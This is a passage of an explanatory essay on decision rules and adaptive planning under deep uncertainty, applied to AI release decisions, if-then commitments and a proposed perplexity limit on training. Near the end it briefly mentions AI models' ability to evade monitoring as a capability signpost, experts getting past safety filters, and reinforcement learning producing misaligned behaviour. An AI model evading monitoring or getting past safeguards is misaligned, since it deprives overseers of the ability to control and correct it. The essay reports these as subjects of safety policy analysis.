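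The rule follows from a few conditions on preferences, one of which concerns hedging. Someone indifferent between betting on black and on red from urn B should be at least as happy to let a fair coin choose the colour. Whatever the urn contains, the coin guarantees a 50% chance of winning, so an ambiguity-averse person may strictly prefer it.

A weaker rule that also uses a set of probabilities is to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* presents this rule as a standard for choices that can be justified objectively, and the worst-case rule as one for choices that people have to make without such a justification. The weaker rule cannot rank any two of the developer's options, since each is better than the others at some probability in the range.

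Critics usually say the worst-case rule is too cautious. The developer would delay even if nearly all its evidence pointed to 0.01%, as long as 5% stayed in the range. The result also depends on which probabilities the developer includes. If it includes every probability it can't strictly rule out, the top of the range may approach 100%, and the developer will never release anything. In practice, the worst-case rule is close to the "show safety" rule for company policies, and it gives a developer the same incentive to publish a narrow range.

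### Weighing both ends, and minimising regret

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951 that scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With equal weights, full release scores (9.9 − 40)/2 = −15.05, restricted release scores 1.99 and delay scores 0, so the developer chooses restricted release. It would choose full release only if it put less than about 7% of the weight on the worst case, and delay only if it put more than about 70% there.

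The weight is meant to express how pessimistic the decision-maker is. Hurwicz's rule considers the best case as well as the worst, but it ignores everything between them, and there is no obvious way to choose the weight. Two officials who accept the same evidence and hold the same values could disagree simply because one is more pessimistic.

Minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler credit to Savage, instead compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. If p is 5%, delay would have been best, so the developer's regret is 40 for full release and 3 for restricted release. If p is 0.01%, full release would have been best, so the regret is 9.9 for delay and 2.92 for restricted release. The developer chooses restricted release because its largest regret is 3, compared with 9.9 for delay and 40 for full release.

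This rule is less one-sided than the worst-case rule because it counts missed benefits as well as harm. The next table shows how high the top of the range can go before the developer changes its decision, if the bottom stays at 0.01%.

| Rule | Full release if the top is below | Delay if the top is above |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.375% | 3.5% |
| Even weighting of best and worst | 0.74% | 7.0% |
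| Minimax regret | 0.74% | 8.5% |

All three rules make the developer more cautious as the top rises, but the worst-case rule does so much sooner.

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also delay and spend heavily on defences, which has a payoff of −10 + 400p. At p = 5% this payoff is 10, so the regret at that probability rises to 13 for restricted release and to 10 for delay. The defences have a maximum regret of about 20, because they waste money if p is low. Delay now has the smallest maximum regret, so adding an option the developer rejects has changed its choice from restricted release to delay. Whoever lists the options can therefore influence the decision without changing the evidence.

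Restricted release also does well partly because the example assumes that it gives up 30% of the benefits and removes 80% of the risk. If the safeguards removed only 30% of the risk, its payoff would be 7 − 700p, and it would not be the single best option at any value of p. Minimax regret would then favour delay, so a compromise is worth choosing under a wide range only if its safeguards work.

### Giving each probability a weight

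Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses the whole range and still allows for caution. The decision-maker gives each possible probability a weight, calculates the expected utility under each one, and passes the results through a curve, φ, before averaging them:

V = Σ wᵢ φ(EUᵢ)

If φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary expected-value rule. If φ bends downwards, possible losses count for more than equally large gains. One convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−ax)/a, where a measures aversion to ambiguity.

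Suppose the developer thinks there is a 3.8% chance that p is 5% and a 96.2% chance that it is 0.01%, which gives a mean of 0.2%. The table converts each option's score back into the sure payoff the developer would consider equally good.

| Ambiguity aversion a | Full release | Restricted release | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 0 | Full release |
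| 0.05 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 0 | Restricted release |
| 1.2 | −37.3 | −0.3 | 0 | Delay |

The worst-case rule is the limit of this one as a grows without bound.

Klibanoff and colleagues say the advantage of their rule is that it separates what people believe from how they feel about uncertainty. Under the worst-case rule, someone might use a larger set of probabilities because they know less or because they are more cautious, and an observer can't tell which. With the smooth rule, the developer and its regulator could agree on the 3.8% and argue openly about the value of a.

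The obvious difficulty is choosing the weights. Bradley and colleagues ask why someone who struggles to form precise probabilities should find it easier to form precise weights for those probabilities. Denti and Pomatto (2022) gave the rule a new theoretical foundation and showed that the weights and the curve can be recovered from a person's choices. They focus on cases where the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That belief makes sense for draws from an urn, but much less for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

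### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

Under the expected-value and worst-case rules, multiplying every payoff by the same number never changes the choice. Bradley and colleagues find this odd. Building a nuclear plant near a town and riding a bus without a ticket both carry a small, imprecise chance of a bad outcome, but it seems reasonable to be more careful about the nuclear plant.

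Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, suggests that people should rely on a belief only if they are confident enough in it for the stakes involved. The decision-maker lists several ranges, each inside the next. The narrowest contains the best estimates, and the wider ones contain probabilities that only a more cautious person would take seriously. The stakes determine which range to use, and the decision-maker then applies another rule to that range. For the developer, using the worst-case rule, it might look like this:

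| Stakes | Range to use for p | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 0.3% | Full release |
| Medium | 0.03% to 1% | Restricted release |
| High | 0.01% to 5% | Delay |

A developer could then rely on its best estimates for changes that could do little damage, and use the full range for its most capable model.

This approach needs only a ranking of confidence, not numerical weights, so it suits reports that describe confidence in words. In 2013, for example, the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely (at least 66%) to be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely (at most 10%) to exceed 6 °C. A government making a decision that requires only medium confidence can assume that the chance of exceeding 6 °C is at most 10%. If the decision requires high confidence, the government can use only the first statement, which allows a chance of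 up to 34%, because all the probability outside that range could lie above 6 °C.

Hill also answers a classic argument for using single probabilities. According to this argument, a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument assumes that people would buy or sell each bet at the same price. Suppose an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black ones and at least 20 white ones. A cautious person might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if a ball drawn at random is black, and refuse to sell it for less than $800,000. Nobody can exploit that gap to guarantee the person a loss, and the person might reasonably accept a much narrower gap if the prize were $1.

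But the approach doesn't settle the most contentious choices, which are how much confidence a given decision requires and which rule to apply to the resulting range. If the developer decided that its release needed only medium confidence, it would switch from delay to restricted release without learning anything new. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not apply a related proposal coherently, and that trying to do so might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend the proposal as a modest step towards more consistent language that would also help people use confidence judgments in decisions.

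### Looking for an option that is good enough

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends robust satisficing instead of trying to find the best option. Decision-makers first decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

The developer's choice then depends on its standard:

- If any payoff of at least 0 will do, delay is good enough at every p, and restricted release only up to 3.5%.
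- If the payoff must be at least 1, delay never qualifies. Restricted release qualifies up to 3%, and full release up to 0.9%.
- If the payoff must be at least 6.5, full release qualifies up to 0.35%, and restricted release only up to 0.25%.

A more demanding standard therefore makes the developer take more risk, because only the riskier options can meet it.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two problems. One is that measuring how wide a set of circumstances is may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. Suppose the developer wants a payoff of at least 1 and compares full release with the spending on defences. The defences are good enough when p is between 2.75% and 5%, which is 45% of the range, while full release is good enough over 18% of it. On a logarithmic scale, the defences cover only about 10% of the range and full release covers 72%. Choosing a scale is therefore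 much like choosing a distribution for p, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may be answerable. It does not arise when comparing full with restricted release, because restricted release is good enough wherever full release is, and at higher values of p as well.

The other problem is how to justify settling for "good enough" instead of choosing the option that does best across the range. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most votes wins. In this comparison, the possible futures are the voters, and the rule picks the option that is good enough in the most futures. The analogy gives the rule some support, but it also shows the same weakness, because someone has to decide which futures to count and whether to weight them equally.

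Analysts can also define "good enough" in terms of regret. If the developer will accept a regret of up to 3, restricted release qualifies at every p in the range. Full release qualifies only if p is at most 0.75%, and delay only if p is at least 2%. Researchers often use regret this way when they look for options that are robust across large numbers of computer-generated scenarios.

### Refusing free information

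A serious objection to ambiguity aversion is that it can make people give something up to avoid information. Suppose the developer follows the worst-case rule and knows that p is exactly 0.2%, so it plans a full release worth 8. It can run one more test, which is equally likely to show a red or a green light, but nobody knows how the lights relate to the danger. This causes dilation, so after either result p could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4%. In the worst case, 0.4%, restricted release is worth 6.2 and full release is worth 6, so the developer will restrict the release whichever light it sees. By its present estimate of p, restricted release is worth only 6.6, which is 1.4 less than full release. If the developer foresees this, it should be willing to give up as much as 1.4 to avoid seeing the result.

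Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an urn of 120 balls to argue that the worst-case rule can lead people to abandon their own plans. Forty balls are black, and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who follows the rule would rather bet on "red or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning, than on "black or yellow", which might have only a 1/3 chance. Suppose the person will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between black and red. Both bets win if it is yellow, so the choice matters only if it isn't. In that case, the chance of black is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case rule now favours black, so the person ends up with "black or yellow", the bet that had looked worse.

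The person can respond in several ways, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to each. Someone who doesn't foresee the switch might pay a small fee for the chance to bet on "red or yellow" and end up with "black or yellow," which they could have had for free. Someone who does foresee it will refuse to learn whether the ball is yellow. Someone who sticks to the original plan may let money already spent affect later choices. In their example, a person who has paid 3 to add a prize for yellow then bets on red if the ball isn't yellow, while a person who hasn't paid bets on black, although both face the same remaining choice.

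Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the person refuses to look only because they want to be held to a plan, not because they dislike information. If they could commit in advance to betting on red, looking would do no harm, because they could always plan to ignore what they learn. In refusing, they weigh the value of information against the value of commitment. Siniscalchi changes the example so that the information is useful, and finds that its value exactly offsets the harm from being unable to commit.

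Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the critics have misdescribed what people plan for. An investor in a drug company may think it could announce whether its new product has failed, publish the full trial results, or say nothing. A sensible plan covers all the announcements the investor thinks possible, but the standard argument assumes only one kind. Hill shows that once the plan covers the right possibilities, people refuse information only if accepting it would mean losing other information they had expected to receive, in which case it isn't really free.

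These replies show that ambiguity-averse people need not be confused, but their behaviour may still be harmful. For example, a developer has a problem if it avoids a safety test because it doesn't trust itself to respond well to the result. It could commit in advance to how it will respond, or find out what the possible results would mean before it runs the test.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why people avoid the unknown urn. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, and people carry that suspicion into experiments where nobody could have rigged the bet. On this view, a regulator has good reason to be wary of an uncertain estimate from a company that will profit from the release, and less reason if the source is disinterested.

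### When the possible losses have no limit

So far the cost of a catastrophe has been fixed at 1,000. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the expected-value rule can break down when the size of the loss is uncertain too. Suppose a disaster reduces society's consumption to e^(−z) of its normal level, so that a larger z is a worse disaster. In a common model of risk aversion, an extra unit of consumption is then worth e^(ηz), where η measures how strongly people want to avoid being poor. Its average value is:

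E[e^(ηz)] = ∫ e^(ηz) f(z) dz

If the distribution f(z) is a bell curve with a known spread, its tail shrinks faster than e^(ηz) grows, and the average is finite. But if people have to estimate the spread from limited data, they should average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, which shrinks only as a power of z, so the average is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the average finite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means society should sacrifice almost everything it has now to secure a little more consumption in the worst possible future.

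William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He considered the second condition implausible because it means people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, and they don't. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also argued for a limit on that value. With a limit, the average is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Pindyck added that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes, and society can't spend nearly everything it has on each of them.

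Weitzman did not take the infinity literally either, and stressed how much the answer depends on where the analyst sets the limit. The release example shows the same dependence. Suppose a full release has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and each tenfold larger loss is half as likely. Each tenfold step then adds five times as much expected loss as the one before. Restricted release still cuts the chance of each loss to a fifth.

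| Largest loss counted | Expected loss from full release | Choice by expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Full release |
| 10,000 | 6 | Restricted release |
| 100,000 | 31 | Restricted release |
| 1,000,000 | 156 | Delay |

With no limit, both kinds of release would have an infinite expected loss. If delay also carried a small risk of this kind, perhaps because a less careful competitor would release its model first, all three expected losses would be infinite and the rule could not rank the options. Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that a limit solves the mathematical problem, but the developer still has to choose the limit, and in this example that choice matters more than any further work on the probabilities of ordinary accidents.

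### When more research is worth paying for

The value of information is the improvement in expected payoff from learning something before choosing. If the loss from a catastrophe is again 1,000 and the developer chooses by expected value, research on p can help only if it might move the mean of p across 0.375% or 3.5%.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 9.8% chance that p is 5% and a 90.2% chance that it is 0.01%, which gives a mean of 0.5%. Without more research, it restricts the release, for an expected payoff of 6. If it could learn p exactly before deciding, it would delay if p were 5% and make a full release if p were 0.01%, for an expected payoff of about 8.9. Perfect information is therefore worth about 2.9, which is the most any study of p can be worth.

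Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test raises an alarm 90% of the time if p is 5% and 10% of the time if p is 0.01%.

| Result | Probability of the result | Mean of p afterwards | Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18% | 2.5% | Restricted release | 2.0 |
| No alarm | 82% | 0.07% | Full release | 9.3 |

The average payoff is about 8.0, so the test is worth 2.0. All of that value comes from the chance that no alarm sounds, because the developer would restrict the release without the test, and an alarm wouldn't change that. In the earlier valve example, all of the value came from the chance of finding a crack. In both cases, the test is valuable because one result would change the decision, and that result can either narrow the range or widen it.

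A wide range can also settle a decision. If p is between 0.4% and 3.4%, the top is more than eight times the bottom, but restricted release is the best option throughout. Every rule that considers only how the three options do across the range, including expected value, the worst case and minimax regret, therefore leads to that choice, and more research on p would be worth nothing. A narrower range, from 0.3% to 0.45%, leaves the choice open. Even then, research is worth little because the options are almost equally good. If the two ends are equally likely, perfect information is worth only 0.3.

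If each group in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk set p equal to its probability of an existential catastrophe, the concerned group (at 20%) would delay and the skeptics (at 0.12%) would make a full release. The groups expected one of their best questions to narrow their disagreement by about one percentage point, which would change neither choice.

The value of research depends on the decision rule. With a range from 0.01% to 5%, a developer using the worst-case rule benefits only from a study that could bring the top below 3.5%, not from one that could only raise the bottom. Under minimax regret, the developer restricts the release and would change that decision only if the top fell below 0.74%, the top rose above 8.5%, or the bottom rose above 2%. If the bottom rose above 2% and the top stayed at 5%, it would delay, because the largest regret for delay would then be less than 3,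 the largest regret for restricted release.

Research also takes time. If the developer delays release while it runs the test above, it loses part of the 6 that a restricted release would have brought in the meantime. Losing a third of the 6 would cancel out the test's value of 2.0. The developer could instead start a restricted release while the test runs and expand it if there is no alarm, as long as it can still withdraw the model after a bad result.

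## Planning methods tried in practice, and their use for AI

The decision rules assume that the developer chooses once among three options. Water planners, flood engineers and nuclear regulators have faced wide ranges for decades, and they rarely work that way. They look for conditions that would make a plan fail and then change the plan, build in a safety margin, or take a first step now and leave later steps until they know more.

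### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND book from 2003, gave up predicting the long-term future and asked which actions today would turn out acceptably across a vast range of plausible futures. Their method, robust decision making, runs in a loop:

1. Planners agree on what counts as success, which facts are uncertain and which plans to consider.
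2. They use a computer model to work out how each plan performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for conditions that a plan's failures have in common.
4. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again.

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as stress-testing plans.

Suppose the AI developer puts p, the chance that a full release causes a catastrophe, between 0.01% and 5%, and thinks the safeguards in a restricted release remove between 30% and 90% of that risk. If r is the risk that remains, the payoffs are 10 − 1,000p for full release, 7 − 1,000r for restricted release and 0 for delay. A plan fails if its regret, measured as in minimax regret by how far its payoff falls below the best option's, is more than 3.

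| Plan | Fails when | Share of futures, p spaced evenly on a log scale | Share of futures, p spaced evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | p is above 1.3%, or safeguards would remove more than 0.6 points of risk | 26% | 80% |
| Restricted release | r is above 1% | 10% | 42% |
| Delay | p is below 0.7%, or r is below 0.4% | 76% | 26% |

Restricted release fails least often in the third column and delay fails least often in the fourth, so the ranking of plans by these shares again depends on the choice of scale. The conditions in the second column don't depend on the scale, and the developer can learn from them that restricted release goes wrong only if a lot of risk gets past the safeguards.

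The developer can now revise the plan to start with a restricted release, measure r, and withdraw the model a tenth of the way through the planned period if r is above 0.7%. If the risk builds up evenly over time, the worst possible expected loss is a tenth of 28, or 2.8, and the revised plan succeeds in every future. If measuring r took a fifth of the period, the worst loss would be 5.6 and the plan could fail again.

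RAND researchers applied the method to the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The plan did badly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the groundwater, all at the same time. Using water more efficiently from the start, and adding supplies later if conditions worsened, made the plan much less vulnerable. The researchers could show this without agreement on the probability of a drier climate.

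The method still relies on the computer model. If the model lacks a mechanism, all of its thousands of futures lack it too.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

The revised release plan follows a simple form of dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2013. Planners work out when each action would stop being good enough and which actions could replace it. They then choose signposts to monitor and trigger points, the values at which to start the next action.

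London's flood plan is an early example. Engineers designed the Thames Barrier, movable gates spanning about 500 metres of river, to last until 2030 and to protect against a flood with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year, according to changingclimate.ca's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise after that, and building the wrong replacement would be expensive and hard to undo. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, therefore published Thames Estuary 2100 in 2012, a plan that keeps several replacements open. The plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency checks indicators every 5 years, including the state of the flood defences and the rate of sea level rise, and updates the plan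 every 10 years.

One trigger depends on the water level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold as 5.24 metres above the standard zero for British maps. Once the level with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reached in any year exceeds that, the defences downstream of the barrier need to be raised by 0.3 or 0.6 metres in the first stage. Engineers also need to keep closures to an average of about 50 a year so that they have time to maintain the barrier, but a higher sea means more closures. Raising the walls upstream would let them leave the gates open for higher tides.

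A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for building:

trigger level = level at which the old defence fails − rate of rise × time needed to build

Suppose London needs a new barrier once the sea has risen by 0.6 metres, and planning and building take 30 years. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, work has to start in 70 years, when the rise has reached 0.42 metres. At 15 millimetres a year, it has to start in 10 years, at 0.15 metres. If the rise accelerates, the planners need to notice and lower the rise that triggers work, but they don't need to know today which rate is right.

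The agency made that kind of correction in its first full review. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The replacement must be working by 2070. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but new estimates put the costs of all the options closer together, so the agency kept them all open.

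The hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises this "wait-and-see attitude" in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of an article about the barrier. The existing barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953, and the plan allows 30 years between the decision and the deadline. The agency replies that it already plans for a high official projection of sea level rise. Both may be right. Waiting may allow a better choice, but the plan leaves almost no spare time if construction takes as long as it did last time.

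### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, a co-author of the argument for robust satisficing, developed a more mathematical method called info-gap theory. The analyst starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a plan stops being good enough:

robustness = the largest h for which the plan is good enough at every value within h of the estimate

Suppose the developer needs a payoff of at least 1, it estimates p at 0.2%, and safeguards remove 80% of the risk. Full release meets that requirement for p up to 0.9%, so its robustness is 0.7 percentage points. Restricted release meets it for p up to 3%, so its robustness is 2.8 points. The developer therefore chooses restricted release, without having to judge how likely each value of p is.

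The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that the method examines only values near an estimate that, under severe uncertainty, may be little better than a guess. For example, the developer might also consider the earlier option of heavy spending on defences, which is good enough only if p is at least 2.75%. With an estimate of 2.8%, restricted release has a robustness of 0.2 points and the defences 0.05. With an estimate of 2.95%, the figures swap and the developer chooses the defences. A change of 0.15 points in the estimate reverses the decision, although the full range is 5 points wide.

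Defenders can sensibly reply that an analyst should try several estimates, but trying estimates across the whole range is already most of what robust decision making involves.

### Margins at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have to approve a definite design, so they can't wait for seismologists to agree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance starts from the mean hazard curve. If A is the shaking that the mean curve gives for once in 10,000 years, and R is the ratio of the once-in-100,000-years shaking to A, then for most sites:

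design shaking = A × the larger of 1 and 0.6 × R^0.8

If A is 0.30 g and R is 2, the design shaking is about 0.31 g. For added margin, the commission also expects engineers to be 95% confident that a new plant's chance of failure is below 5% at 1.67 times the design shaking, or 0.52 g here.

Designing for the mean hazard curve automatically raises the design level when estimates of shaking vary widely. With a typical slope of 2.5 for the hazard curve and a spread of 0.5 in the estimates, it requires about 37% more strength than designing for the median curve. With a spread of 0.9, it requires 2.75 times the strength that the median curve does. Disagreement among experts therefore costs money but doesn't prevent a decision, and the Swiss plants had to reassess their safety while the argument over PEGASOS was still unsettled.

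This works because engineers can put pumps and cabinets on a shaking table and measure how much shaking breaks them. A margin for an AI system would need a similar measure of how much worse conditions could get before the safeguards failed. Developers have some relevant measurements, such as how many hours experts need to get past a filter, but no accepted way to convert them into a margin against catastrophe.

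### Do these methods beat optimisation?

In 2007, Robert Lempert and Myles Collins compared maximising expected utility, a precautionary rule, and three versions of robust decision making. In their simulation, a town can profit from polluting a lake, but beyond some unknown threshold the lake turns foul, perhaps permanently. The three robust versions produced similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. MacGillivray cites their study in making the case for robust methods.

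Robust methods offer less benefit when there are few options or when the probabilities are well founded. If the developer chooses restricted release instead of full release, it gives up 1.4 if p is 0.2% and saves 37 if p is 5%, again assuming that safeguards remove 80% of the risk. If those are the only two possible values of p, restricted release, the robust choice, is better on average as long as the probability that p is 5% is at least 3.6%. A developer who is confident that this probability is lower should optimise instead.

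In 2012 Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied robust decision making and info-gap theory to the same climate problem and got similar but not identical recommendations. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but both analyses relied on a simulated climate and economy.

There is very little evidence about how these methods affect real outcomes. Nobody can rerun the last two decades in California with a water plan from a conventional analysis, and London won't have to choose a new barrier until 2040. Comparisons can also be unfair to optimisation, because an analyst who maximises expected value can include plans that change as information arrives. Some of the advantage of robust plans may come from this flexibility rather than from the rule for choosing among them.

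### From driverless cars to if-then commitments

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND applied robust decision making to a question of AI policy. They asked whether to allow driverless cars on the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or to wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of simulated futures, allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly every one, partly because cars already in use would improve faster.

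Those cars would cause harm one crash at a time, so regulators would see that a policy was mistaken while they could still change it. The method has been applied much less often to general-purpose AI. It requires a model that connects policies to outcomes, and existing models of AI risk cover only narrow parts of the problem, such as ransomware.

AI companies have gone further with a form of adaptive planning that doesn't need such a model. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies name these abilities in advance. To test for one, a developer might have novices simulate the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model's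 help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that conditional promises like these, to add safeguards if a model develops dangerous abilities, suit people with very different beliefs about the pace of progress. Someone who thinks those abilities are decades away can readily agree, because they don't expect to need the safeguards soon. Open Philanthropy also warns that the promises depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to be good enough. When it is unclear whether a model has met the condition, a company can still add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025.

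### Resilience, and how much to spend on it

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend that governments build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of shocks, for example by fixing vulnerable software, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents. They also want policies that reduce uncertainty, such as better monitoring of how people use AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure.

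Earthquake policy offers some support for this. Strong buildings protect people whether or not anyone forecasts the earthquake, but MacGillivray recounts that from the 1960s China's leaders saw prediction as a faster and cheaper solution. A claimed success in the 1970s made the prediction programme a source of national pride. China turned decisively towards reducing the damage only after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, which the forecasters missed.

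But protection can attract people to danger. After the Wenchuan earthquake, engineers built dams in steep gullies to hold back flows of mud and rock, and MacGillivray suspects that these encouraged people to settle below them. In Gansu province, such dams collapsed and worsened a flow that killed 1,756 people. Companies that trust their monitoring might likewise give AI agents more control over their networks. Planning for recovery also doesn't help with a catastrophe that nobody survives, which is the case where Narayanan and Kapoor's critics disagree with them most.

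In 2025, the Stanford economist Charles Jones used the amounts people already pay to avoid ordinary risks of death to estimate how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of national income each year was justified, even with no weight on future generations.

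Suppose a country with an output of $90,000 per person spends 1% of it each year for ten years, or $9,000 per person in total. The spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.09 percentage points.

| Risk without the spending | Share of the risk that the spending must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

A government that thought the risk was anywhere from 1% to 10% could approve the budget without narrowing the range, provided the spending would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk were 0.1%, there would be nearly no case for the budget. The least certain number is the share of the risk that spending can remove, for which there is no track record. Research on that share could be more useful than another survey about the risk itself.

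### A limit that moves

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed something closer to the Thames plan. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

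For a yardstick, they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier. AI companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how surprised it is, on average, by text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(each token, given the ones before it), and perplexity = e^loss

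If the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in this kind of prediction underlies most advances in AI. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know which ones (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

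Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises them.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,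 almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4 would have done little to slow OpenAI during that time.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by training a model in a way that raises its loss without making it less capable. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.69 and trains it to give a probability of one in a million to a word that makes up 1% of the test text. The loss rises to 0.82, although the model has forgotten nothing useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover make the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), using the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing development. They also think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

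Limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies also split text into tokens differently, which changes their models' loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 90 on a passage, the one that splits it into 130 tokens has a loss of 0.69 per token, and the one that splits it into 180 has a loss of 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on a secret set of test texts.

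It is unclear how much a perfectly enforced limit would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that openly released models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to leading companies, because companies under a limit would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

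Kaplan would keep loss as a signpost alongside overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several signposts makes gaming harder, because a developer would have to distort all of them at once, but companies must also agree on what to do when the signposts conflict.

### Enough warning

Adaptive plans work on the Thames because the sea rises slowly, tide gauges measure it well, and planners can still change the plan. AI meets these conditions only in part.

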